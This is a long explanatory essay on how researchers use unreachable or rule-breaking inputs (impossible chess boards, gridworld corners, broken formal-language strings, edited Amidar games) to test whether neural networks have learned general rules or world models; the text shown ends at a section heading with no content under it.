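# What a model's behavior in impossible states shows about its world model

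## Unreachable states and what they can test

An unreachable state is a situation that the rules of a domain cover but that no legal sequence of events produces. For example, no legal chess game can produce a board with fifteen white knights. White begins with two knights and eight pawns, so promoting every pawn to a knight would give only ten. The rules still determine how each of the fifteen knights can move. Researchers place trained neural networks in such states to find out what the networks have learned. A network trained on legal games cannot have stored a move for the fifteen-knight board, so a legal move there suggests that the network learned how knights move. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the same move.

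A *state* is all the information about a situation that determines what can happen next under the rules. In chess, this is where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details such as castling rights. The *transition rule* is the function that maps a state to the next state for each move, or simply to the list of legal moves. A *history* is the sequence of moves that led to a state from a permitted start. Because the transition rule depends only on the state, it is defined even for a state that no history could produce.

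### A grid with squares the agent can never enter

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent travels to a goal. The agent starts every episode on the same square and can move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, so it can never reach the corners above and below its start. But the upper left corner is a valid square, and an agent placed there could still reach the goal.

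On a smaller grid of five columns and five rows, the agent starts in the middle of the left column, the goal is the bottom right corner, and the rules forbid moves off the grid. The agent can reach three squares in the second column and every square in the remaining three columns, which makes 19 reachable squares including the start. The other six are unreachable. An agent placed in the top left corner would be four rows above and four columns left of the goal, so it would have to move right and down at every step. This correct answer follows from the same transition rule that governs the other 24 squares.

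If the agent receives the grid as a picture, most possible pictures are static and show no grid. Witty and colleagues exclude these because a state has to lie in the domain of the transition function, and they would not expect any agent to perform well on random pixels. No move has a defined outcome when the screen shows static, so no response is right or wrong, and an experimenter learns nothing about rules from the agent's behavior. The same is true of a string of nonsense tokens (the units of text that a language model reads).

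### Four kinds of unfamiliar state

Suppose the trained agent always descends first and then goes straight along the bottom row. It never sees the center of the grid, although the center is only two straight moves from the start. The center is an *off-policy state*, which means that it can be reached, but not by following the agent's policy, its own way of acting. Testers can produce such states by forcing a few random moves. But as Witty and colleagues point out, the agent may have visited an off-policy state before. Agents usually wander during training, and an outside evaluator often has no record of where they went.

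An *excluded state* is also reachable, but the experimenter has removed it from the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, filtered out positions that arise only when a pawn crosses the board and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. The filter has to apply to states, not just histories, because different histories can lead to the same state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello. To check for memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and withheld every game that began with it. They noted that the remaining games can still reach some of the same boards through a different order of moves.

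An *unreachable state* is one that no legal history produces, even though the transition rule is defined for it. Reachability always depends on the permitted starts. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start has a nonzero chance of leading to it. By that definition, a gridworld with a new background color is unreachable because no action repaints the background, even though the color doesn't affect any move. Unreachable states can therefore be very ordinary or very odd, and a test set can mix them with reachable ones. For example, one of the chess sets that Mészáros and colleagues built has between three and fifteen white knights on the board, and promotion can produce a third knight but not a fifteenth.

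A *rule-breaking input* has already violated one rule of the domain, so only the remaining rules can still hold. This case arises when the input is a sequence. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, used strings that obey two rules: the letters a and b occur equally often, and every a comes before every b. The prompt "bbaab" permanently breaks the ordering rule, but adding one more a would satisfy the equal-count rule, with three of each letter. *Rule extrapolation* means continuing to follow one rule after the input has broken another. The correct answer is less settled here than in the corner of the grid, where every rule is still in force. The researchers call rule extrapolation desirable but concede that they have no reason why a rational system would have to do it. A perfect training score doesn't settle the question either.

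### What counts as a world model

The survey *World Models* (2026) uses "world model" in the broad sense of an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to an agent's actions. Most of the experiments on impossible boards test for a world model in the narrow sense, which is an internal representation of the current state that the network keeps up to date and uses to produce its outputs.

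Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to make the narrow use exact. Let W be the world and let α be the observation function that turns the world into the network's input. Cut the network in two at some layer, so that f₁ turns the input into internal activations and f₂ turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

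φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In the grid, M could be the agent's column and row. The equation then requires g, which reads the column and row from the activations, to give the same result as φ, which reads them directly from the grid. Both functions must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, because a complex enough g could extract almost anything. In practice, g is usually a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property of the state from the activations.

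Li and his co-authors add three conditions to rule out trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers M from the raw input. If the input already lists the agent's coordinates, finding them inside the network does not show that the network learned them. The world model is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers M from the output, since a network whose task is to report coordinates must contain them. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on M, so that changing the represented column and row changes the chosen move to match. Without this last condition, a probe might read off information that the rest of the network does not use.

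The definition doesn't mention accuracy. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a stored table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The definition also leaves out the effects of actions. A network could represent its square on the grid perfectly and still choose its moves by a bad rule.

Real networks satisfy the equations only roughly. A network "approximately has" a world model if the equality holds to a good approximation, but studies differ on how good it must be, and some researchers have accepted readings that beat chance but fall well short of perfect. The mismatch may be noise, or it may come from miscellaneous shortcuts that operate alongside the world model. Li and colleagues therefore read an approximate fit as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the system's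 behavior. An average also hides where the errors fall. A representation that is right for 95% of states could be slightly unreliable everywhere, or it could be perfect for familiar states and absent for unfamiliar ones. Tests on unfamiliar states are needed to distinguish these two cases.

### Three explanations of a perfect record

A model that has made no mistakes in training could be a *lookup table*, a store of whole states paired with answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, link this idea to "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block that imitates intelligence with a huge memorized table. When a state is missing from the table, the output depends entirely on a default. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example,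 an agent chooses its moves from a dictionary of recent histories and moves at random when the dictionary has no matching entry.

The model could instead be a collection of *local rules*, or heuristics, each of which depends on a small part of the state and pushes the output in one direction. The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes one such rule in the Othello network. When a player moves on A4 and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward one player's color. The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

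The model could instead compute one general rule over the whole state. For the grid, one such rule is that the rows left to descend must never outnumber the columns left to cross.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a way to measure the difference. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of what the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D). A lookup table doesn't compress the data, because it grows with every case it stores. On a 100-by-100 grid, the table would need thousands of entries, the general rule would still be one sentence long, and local rules would fall in between.

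The three mechanisms lead to different expectations for the two test squares.

| Mechanism | Center square (off-policy) | Top left corner (unreachable) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Correct if training ever passed through the square; otherwise the default | No entry, so the default; a random legal move is correct half the time |
| Local rules | Usually correct, if training covered similar squares | Correct or not, depending on which conditions the model learned |
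| General rule | Correct | Correct |

The center square is a poor test for telling the mechanisms apart. An agent that learns by filling in a table could, with enough exploration, visit every reachable square and find the best move for each. It would then pass any off-policy test, although Witty and colleagues note that most observers would not say it generalizes. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that a policy can react correctly in every reachable state and still be arbitrarily bad in unreachable ones.

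A perfect record on observed transitions is equally weak evidence when the model explicitly predicts the next state. The system in *Twin* (2026) plays unfamiliar games by building a model of each one, and that model must reproduce every recorded transition before the system makes a scored move. A model that had only memorized those transitions would pass this check, so *Twin* also tests the models on actions that the agent had never taken in states it had visited. Four of the game models scored above 91%, but another that had also reproduced every recorded transition scored 9.9%.

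The top left corner is a better test, but an agent can pass it using only local rules. Suppose an agent goes straight in the left column, and in the other columns goes right and down until it reaches the bottom row, then goes straight. These rules work from every reachable square from which the goal is still attainable, because the only reachable square in the left column is the start, where going straight is fine. They fail in the top left corner, where one straight move puts the goal out of range. But if the left-column rule is removed and the other rules apply everywhere, the agent succeeds from the corner too, without ever comparing rows with columns. The choice of test state also matters, because the goal is attainable from five of the six unreachable squares and the original rules succeed from four of those five.

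Failure in the corner is evidence that the agent hasn't learned the general rule, provided it perceived the picture correctly. If the agent succeeds too consistently for luck to explain, that is evidence against its relying on a table of whole states, but many different sets of local rules could still explain the success.

The local rules a model learns depend partly on which states its training covers. Weltevrede and colleagues built a cross-shaped grid with four training tasks in which, along the best routes, the background color always matched the correct move. An agent that trained mostly on those routes did poorly when the color was new. An agent that also explored the other reachable squares, where color was unrelated to the correct move, did much better. Training on more of the reachable states improved behavior in unreachable ones, apparently because the agent could no longer rely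 on color to choose its moves.

The mechanisms are also less distinct than they appear in the table. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* observed that a circuit for adding numbers consists of many simple local operations, none of which looks like an algorithm. If a short description generates the whole list of local rules, the list may be a general rule that runs in parallel. Mixtures are also likely. Beckmann and Queloz argue that memorized fragments, heuristics and compact general mechanisms coexist within one language model. If so, a test result applies to whichever mechanism handled the tested state, and another state may engage a different one.

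### Two ways to create the state

Some models accept a complete state as input. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues takes a line of text that lists every piece on the board, so the experimenter can type in a position that no game produces. For a game agent that takes screen images as input, the experimenter can alter the simulator and use it to render the result.

A network that reads only moves can't be given an unreachable board as input, because any legal list of moves leads to a reachable one. The experimenter instead makes an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations in the middle of a computation. Li and colleagues gave their Othello network an ordinary game, then adjusted its activations until a probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They assembled 1,000 cases in which legal play could produce the edited board and 1,000 in which it could not, and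 compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

Ordinary inputs produce only a limited range of activation patterns, the network's *natural activations*. Editing activations can push them outside that range, where they may resemble noise more than a board. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers studied networks with a running memory. When they drew memory contents uniformly at random, most draws matched no history that could occur, and the networks appeared to break their safety requirements far more often than they really did. However, staying inside the natural range is not a complete solution. Li and colleagues, in their paper on definitions, recommend checking causal claims on activations that no real input produces.

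### Continuing and recognizing

An agent in the top left corner that moves right and down at every step has continued correctly, but it may not have recognized that it could never have reached that corner. The transition rule only determines what follows from the corner. Showing that the corner is unreachable also requires the permitted start and a way to rule out every history that leads there. A model could therefore have a perfect transition rule without representing reachability. It might also detect that an input is unlike anything in its training while being unable to continue from it.

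There are 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board's nine squares with X, O or nothing, but legal play produces only 5,478 of them. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on legal boards and then tested them on unreachable ones. The models responded with ordinary legal moves, just as they did on legal boards, even though probes on their activations distinguished the two kinds of board perfectly at every layer tested.

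Nobody had trained the models to flag an impossible board, so Nagar and Tan consider the legal moves unsurprising and do not count them as evidence about the rules. The probes' perfect scores also do not show that the models had worked out which boards can occur. The probes did equally well on a model not yet trained on the game, and they succeeded partly because of piece counts. For example, a board with five X's and one O can be distinguished from every legal board by its totals alone.

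## Strings that break a grammar rule

Formal languages are convenient for testing rule-breaking inputs because an experimenter can write down every rule. The language discussed earlier, whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, requires equal numbers of a's and b's (R1) and every a before every b (R2). The prompt "abaa" breaks R2, but adding "bb" would still satisfy R1.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small Transformer on this language and then gave it prompts of this kind. A Transformer is the network design behind most current language models, in which each position can draw on all earlier ones. The network often balanced the letters, although its training had not required it to.

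### Why the training data cannot settle the answer

A language model takes a prefix, the part of the string written so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, including a token that ends the string. Let p(s) be the probability that a string from the training distribution begins with the prefix s. Let p(x | s) be the probability that x comes next, and let q(x | s) be the model's estimate of it. The expected loss is

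L(q) = − Σₛ p(s) Σₓ p(x | s) log q(x | s).

The inner sum is the penalty at a single prefix, and it is smallest when the model's estimates match the true probabilities. The outer sum weights each penalty by how often its prefix occurs.

The string "abaa" breaks the grammar rule at its third letter. The prefix "a" is common, and either letter can follow it. After "ab" the string always ends, so a model with minimal loss gives the end token a probability of 1 there and would never generate "aba", though an experimenter can still type it in. No string in the language begins with "aba", so p(aba) = 0. The penalty at that prefix is therefore multiplied by zero and adds nothing to the loss, however bad the model's estimates are. The same holds for "abaa" and every longer string that begins with it.

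Suppose two models give identical estimates for every prefix the language allows, but after "abaa", which it doesn't allow, one writes "bb" and ends the string while the other ends it immediately. Their expected losses are equal because "abaa" has probability zero in the data distribution. For the same reason, neither a test set drawn from that distribution nor unlimited training data can separate them. Reizinger and colleagues call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that the data distribution does not determine how the model behaves on these inputs. Mészáros and colleagues give a smaller example with two binary digits. If the first digit is always 1, the data determine what follows a 1, but a model that fits them perfectly can follow a 0 with anything.

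A real network, however, processes every prefix with the same weights, so a training step that improves its completion of "aab" will usually change its completion of "abaa" as well. The resulting completion depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

### Prefixes that are merely rare

Most text prompts are not strictly impossible. If every prefix has some positive probability, only one set of next-token probabilities minimizes the loss, and infinite data would identify it. But trained models only get close to that minimum, where they can still differ sharply on rare prefixes.

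For example, suppose a prefix occurs once in a million strings and only one token can follow it. A model that gives this token a probability of 1% has an extra expected loss of 0.000001 × ln 100, or about 0.0000046. In the experiment described below, the loss varied by about 0.001 from one training run to the next, roughly two hundred times as much.

Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a distribution p ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution q lacks the property even though KL[p‖q] ≤ ε. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra expected loss from using q when the data come from p. They apply the definition to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. Their proof starts with a distribution that has this ability and changes it only on sequences in the exact format of n examples followed by a question. On those sequences, it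 shifts probability between the two most likely answers until the wrong one is slightly more probable. Under the assumptions of the proof, the total probability of such sequences is at most cⁿ for some constant c below 1, and the divergence shrinks at the same rate. For any ε, a large enough n therefore gives a distribution that is within ε of the original but answers every such prompt wrongly.

The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that training would produce one. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, which Reizinger and colleagues also attribute to inductive bias.

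### The same loss, three different behaviors

Reizinger and colleagues trained the network on all 128 strings in the language that are up to 256 letters long. They tested it on all 256 possible eight-letter prompts. Five of these can begin a string in the language. For the other 251, the researchers checked whether the finished string had equal numbers of a's and b's.

Across 20 training runs with different random starting weights, the networks satisfied R1 on 43.7% of these prompts on average. The worst run scored 33.9% and the best 62.9%. The researchers put chance performance at zero, which is what an untrained network scored.

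They then trained two more sets of networks with an extra loss term, using strings that began with a rule-breaking prompt. The completions left one letter too many for one set and balanced the letters for the other. The loss term covered only the completions, so the networks still got no training in producing the prompts.

| Training | Loss on ordinary strings | R1 satisfied on broken prompts | Range over seeds |
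|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| With unbalanced completions | 0.0223 | 0% | 0–0% |
| With balanced completions | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses differ only a little compared with the gap between 0% and 83%. The experiment therefore confirms the derived result that a low loss on ordinary strings is compatible with both always and never balancing the letters. Only the 43.7% is evidence of how often ordinary training leads to either behavior, because both extra sets of networks were trained directly on broken prompts.

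That figure should be compared with a baseline above zero. Of the 251 prompts, 69 already contain four a's and four b's, so a model that ends every string immediately satisfies R1 on 27.5% of prompts. Another 89 have more a's than b's. A model that adds b's until the counts match, and otherwise ends the string, would succeed on these as well and score 62.9%. The other 93 have more b's than a's, so a model can satisfy R1 only by writing a's after b's, which never happens in the training strings.

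The best ordinary network scored exactly what this b-adding rule would score. The match doesn't prove that the network used the rule, but it shows that a one-sided rule is enough to reach that score. To finish "aaab" correctly in training, a network has to compute how many b's are missing. If it compares totals and ignores the order of the letters, it will also finish "abaa" correctly. A lookup table of the 128 training strings would fail on "abaa" because it has no entry for it. So the results are evidence that the networks didn't rely on a table of whole strings, but they don't show that the networks learned R1 as a rule that applies in both directions.

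### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues asked whether rule extrapolation depends on the Transformer or on this language. They compared five architectures: a linear model; the LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory; the xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM; Mamba, which also carries a compressed state forward; and the Transformer. They trained every architecture on six languages, each defined by two rules, and tested it on prompts whose completions could satisfy R1 but not R2.

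The languages come from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies grammars by the computing machinery they need. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize a *regular* language. *Context-free* languages also need a stack, which can track nested brackets, and *context-sensitive* languages need more than that. The table gives the percentage of broken prompts on which each architecture satisfied R1, averaged over five seeds. Chance is the score of a model that picks every token at random. The last column gives the Transformer's score on prompts that break no rule.

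| Language: R1; R2 | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Transformer, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular: even number of a's; starts with b | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 39.3 |
| Regular: even number of a's; b's before a's | 50.0 | 51.3 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Context-free: equal a's and b's; a's before b's | 15.4 | 27.5 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 100 |
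| Context-free: square brackets nested; parentheses nested | 12.7 | 0 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| Context-sensitive: equal a's, b's and c's; letters in order | 0.3 | 0 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Context-sensitive: square brackets paired; parentheses paired | 12.7 | 0 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 | 100 |

The Transformer did best on three of the four non-regular languages and came within two points of the LSTM on the fourth. On both regular languages, it scored below chance on ordinary prompts as well as broken ones. It hadn't learned the rule, so its failure on broken prompts isn't evidence about extrapolation. The test loss doesn't reveal this problem, since on the first regular language it was nearly the same for both models (0.277 for the Transformer and 0.276 for the LSTM).

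Mészáros and colleagues suspect that the cause is *parity*, whether a count is odd or even, which both regular languages require. Parity is hard because changing any single letter reverses the answer. Other research supports this explanation. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that LSTMs with random weights computed the parity of five-bit strings over 60,000 times more often than randomly chosen functions would. None of 10 million random Transformers computed it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that Transformers that fit functions like parity must be at very steep minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights ruin the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a uniformly random Transformer almost surely fails to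 recognize parity once the inputs are long enough. Mészáros and colleagues also found that making the Transformer larger did not improve its results.

The successes don't all show the same thing. In the language of a's and b's, the linear model scored 27.5%, which is what a model would score by ending every string immediately, and Mamba scored barely higher, at 29.6%. The Transformer scored 65.7%, a little more than a model would score by following the b-adding rule. This suggests that some of the five networks also added missing a's, although the researchers scored only completions that ended.

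The bracket languages are an easier test. Each broken prompt starts with a stray closing parenthesis and an open square bracket, followed by a fully matched sequence. The model only has to close the open square bracket. A local rule such as "close the last open square bracket" is enough, and the stray parenthesis doesn't interfere with it. The 98% scores are therefore weak evidence for a general rule.

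The language with three letters is the strictest test because its prompts are five letters long, so none already has equal counts and ending immediately always fails. The Transformer's 18.7% is low, but about sixty times chance.

The ranking also depends on how the models generate tokens. The table gives results for models that always output their most probable token. When the researchers sampled tokens from the models' probabilities instead, the LSTM came out ahead. The researchers also reported the highest rule accuracy that each run reached, which raises all the scores. Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 46 points for the Transformer on the first regular language.

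They also ran a pilot study with 14 people, who saw three example strings and then completed broken ones. On the language of a's and b's, participants balanced the letters 41.5% of the time and kept the letters in order within the part they wrote 62.3% of the time. So balancing the letters is not an obvious answer.

### What an ideal learner would do

If the data allow every completion, it is unclear why one should count as better than another. Mészáros and colleagues propose an answer based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. It assigns some weight to every computable explanation of the data, and more to those with shorter programs. The length of the shortest program for an explanation is its Kolmogorov complexity, K.

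The original theory treats everything observed as one long sequence, and it gives every possible sequence some probability, so no input is impossible. The researchers make two changes. They separate the training data D from the test prompt, so that the prompt does not affect which explanations the learner believes. They also define an explanation pᵢ as a full list of next-token probabilities for every prefix, including prefixes that the explanation itself considers impossible. After training, each explanation has a weight proportional to

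2^(−K(pᵢ)) × pᵢ(D),

and the prediction for a prompt is the weighted average of what the explanations predict.

The two models that differ only after "abaa" assign the training data the same probability, so pᵢ(D) cancels when we compare their weights, and only program length remains. If the program that balances the letters is 10 bits shorter than the one that stops, it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, however much data there is. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the initial weights stop mattering as data accumulate, but they continue to matter on zero-probability prompts.

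This explains how a rational learner could have a definite answer that the data don't determine, but it doesn't yet show that the answer follows R1. "Add b's until they match the a's, then end" is a short program that fits all the training strings, and it leaves "bba" unbalanced. "Add whichever letter is missing" is about as short and would balance it. Which program the learner prefers depends on the programming language, and nobody can compute K exactly. Mészáros and colleagues claim only that their scheme is consistent with rule extrapolation, and leave a practical approximation to future work.

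*Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects more generally that every actual predictor favors simplicity by some standard, because each one corresponds to some measure of description length. The claim that networks prefer simple rules is therefore informative only if researchers fix the standard before looking at what the networks do.

Mészáros and colleagues trained a Transformer on the language of a's and b's and, at several points during training, computed the probability it gave to every eight-letter string. At the start, the probabilities were roughly even. Then strings with the letters in the right order gained probability, whether or not the counts matched. By the end, nearly all of the probability was on strings that satisfied both rules. The researchers present this as evidence for a simplicity bias in practice, arguing that a learner with such a bias should find the ordering rule first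 because it is simpler than the two rules together. An LSTM went through similar stages, while a Mamba network favored ordered strings even before training.

The sequence fits their account, but it could also arise because the ordering rule is easier to learn. A network can follow that rule by looking at the previous letter, and every b in the training data is an example of it. Matching the counts requires information from the whole string, and a mistake shows up only where the string should end. Each of these plots also follows a single training run, and they show which strings a network generates on its own, not how it completes a prompt that breaks a grammar rule.

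### Does ordinary training prefer short programs?

Later theory partly supports the simplicity account. Practitioners often penalize large weights during training, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the size of the weights is a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. If so, ordinary training favors simplicity in roughly the way Mészáros and colleagues describe.

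Experiments on the same language of a's and b's suggest the opposite. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with a small recurrent network that solved the task exactly and let a genetic algorithm modify it. When they penalized the number of bits needed to describe the network, it stayed at 139 bits and its test loss stayed within 0.1% of the optimum. With a standard penalty on squared weights, the search replaced it with a 600-bit network whose loss was 11.4% above the optimum. With only a size limit, the loss ended 13% above the optimum.

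The damage on this language was slight when the search could change the weights but not the architecture. But gradient descent, the usual training method, also moved networks away from the exact solutions in the three languages where the researchers could apply it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that the correct solution to one simple formal language was not an optimum of the usual training objectives. Abudy and colleagues suggest this is because a small weight can still carry a lot of information in its decimal places. So small weights are not equivalent to a short program in a network of practical size, even if they are in theory. None of these experiments used prompts that break a grammar rule, but the results make it risky to predict a network's completions from the shortest program.

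Even a learner that always preferred the shortest program could miss the intended rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with nearly the same language, written with 0's and 1's. Suppose a learner trains to classify strings on every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 belong to the language. Listing these two strings can take less space than stating the general rule, in which case the shortest program is a lookup table that rejects every longer string. With 128 training strings, as in the experiments above, the general rule is likely to be much shorter than the list.

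Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this dependence on data with a cost that has two parts:

cost = L(rule) + N × D(rule).

L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average extra penalty per example for the rule's wrong predictions. The formula favors a short, inaccurate rule when N is small and a longer, more accurate one as N grows. The researchers trained networks to classify handwritten digits that also carried misleading colors and watermarks, and the features the networks relied on changed with N as the formula predicts. More data did not always help, because with enough of it the networks memorized the watermarks.

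Two rules that agree on every string in the language have the same D in the formula, so N doesn't affect the comparison between them. More of the same data can rule out shortcuts that make mistakes on ordinary strings, but it can't help choose between rules that differ only on strings that break the grammar, such as "abaa".

### What a success is evidence for

The training data do not determine how "abaa" continues, so a network's success in completing it with "bb" is evidence about the learner's inductive bias. This inference would fail if the data determined the answer indirectly, which can happen even when direct examples are missing. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers to predict rows of binary cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. For one rule, Gray hid the correct outputs for 8 of the 32 possible input patterns throughout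 training. When the networks predicted several steps ahead, all ten runs learned the hidden outputs, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When they predicted only one step, accuracy was 63.1%, about what a constant guess would score. Predicting several steps helped because a wrong value for a hidden cell causes errors in later cells, whose correct values the networks did receive. The data therefore determined the hidden outputs indirectly. They provide no such indirect evidence about "abaa", because no training string depends on how it continues.

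Inductive bias can also vary within a single architecture. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fit both of two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one. Only the second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a grammatical question. All 50 seeds scored 100% on ordinary test sentences with every version of the training data. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, the runs that settled into stable behavior scored either 0% or 100%.

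The researchers could change how often the network learned the main-verb rule by changing a secondary task in which it copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, no seed learned the rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. The test sentences are legal English, so they are excluded states rather than rule-breaking inputs, but the result has the same form as that of Reizinger and colleagues, and here no one added a loss term to force it. One success is therefore evidence about a particular combination of architecture, data and seed.

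A network's failure to balance a broken prompt is harder to interpret than its success. The networks that Reizinger and colleagues trained on unbalanced completions never satisfied R1 on a broken prompt, yet they matched a's and b's about as well as the others on ordinary strings. They must have had some way to compare the counts, and they probably used it to keep the counts unequal so consistently on broken prompts. A network that fails to balance "abaa" may therefore represent the counts well but use them differently once the order is broken, either because it learned to or by chance.

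A more direct way to measure inductive bias is to give a trained model many new problems and see how it extrapolates. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tune a model on small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. They then test the model on inputs outside those datasets, checking whether it gives the same answer to inputs that share a state and tends to give different answers to inputs that don't. This method averages over many choices that the data left open, whereas a single prompt that breaks a rule shows only one.

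They applied the general version of the method to a Transformer that predicted the orbits of planets accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. The model showed little bias toward Newtonian mechanics. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

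## A video game agent started in unreachable states

An agent that learns a game by playing it trains only on the states it visits, so its training doesn't determine what it does in an unreachable state. In the same way, the strings of a's and b's don't determine how "abaa" continues. But an unreachable game state doesn't break the game's rules, so some moves are still better than others and an experimenter can score them.

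In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested agents this way on the Atari game Amidar. Earlier researchers had tested game agents in off-policy states, but this appears to be the first systematic study of states that are logically possible but unreachable.

### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

The study's definitions use the *value* of a state, the total future reward an agent can expect from it. Let v_π(s) be the value of state s if the agent follows its policy π, v∗(s) the value under the best possible policy, and v̂(s) the agent's own estimate of the value. The quantities q_π(s, a), q∗(s, a) and q̂(s, a) are the corresponding values when the agent first takes action a in state s.

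An agent generalizes over a set of states if, for every state in the set and every action,

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q∗(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β,

where δ and β are small positive numbers. The first condition requires the agent to predict accurately how well it will do, and the second requires it to do nearly as well as possible. Witty and colleagues call this *interpolation* if the set contains the off-policy states and *extrapolation* if it contains the unreachable ones. *Repetition* is the weakest form. It covers only the states that the agent's own policy visits, and it uses v in place of q:

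|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v∗(s) − v_π(s) < β.

A state is reachable here if some policy leads to it with a probability above a small threshold, so a state that an agent could reach only by extraordinary luck counts as unreachable.

Michael Littman, a co-author of the study, explains in his slides why high reward and accurate estimates are both necessary. An agent that earns high reward with wrong estimates may be doing well for the wrong reason, while one with accurate estimates could be correctly predicting that it will play badly.

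Under these definitions, a fully trained lookup table satisfies repetition and interpolation for any δ and β, however small. Its entries for unreachable states keep their initial values, so only extrapolation distinguishes it from a general policy.

Nobody knows q∗ for a whole video game, so the researchers instead measured the value estimate error, v̂(s) − v_π(s), and the total reward the agent collected. The experiment also needed a control, because a low total could mean that the agent played badly or that the state offered little reward to any player.

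### Amidar and the five edits

In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid. The first visit to each line segment fills it in and earns a reward. There are 88 segments and five enemies, and touching an enemy ends the episode. Every game starts from the same position and the enemies follow fixed routes, so the same actions always produce the same game.

Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, which lets an experimenter move the player and the enemies or change the segments. They trained deep Q-networks to play it. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates q for each action, in this case from the four most recent screen images. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Reward stopped improving after about 50 million actions. The researchers then started the trained agents from edited opening positions.

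As a control, they trained separate agents on each kind of edited game. The table compares the reward of these agents with the baseline, the reward an ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game.

| Edit made before play begins | Reward of agents trained on that edit, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| One vertical line segment added at a random place | 94% |
| Player moved to a random free square, away from the enemies | 90% |
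| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy shifted 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

Most of the edited positions contain only familiar elements. For example, an ordinary agent sees filled segments in every game it plays, but never while the player and all the enemies are still in their starting places, because the player has to move to fill a segment.

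The control can distinguish a difficult state from a failure to generalize. Agents trained on pre-filled boards earned 77% of the baseline, so difficulty doesn't explain why an ordinary agent would earn far less there. The 14% for removed enemies is odd, since fewer enemies should make the game easier, and Witty and colleagues don't explain it. For that edit, the control can't show that a low score is a failure to generalize.

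### How the agents failed

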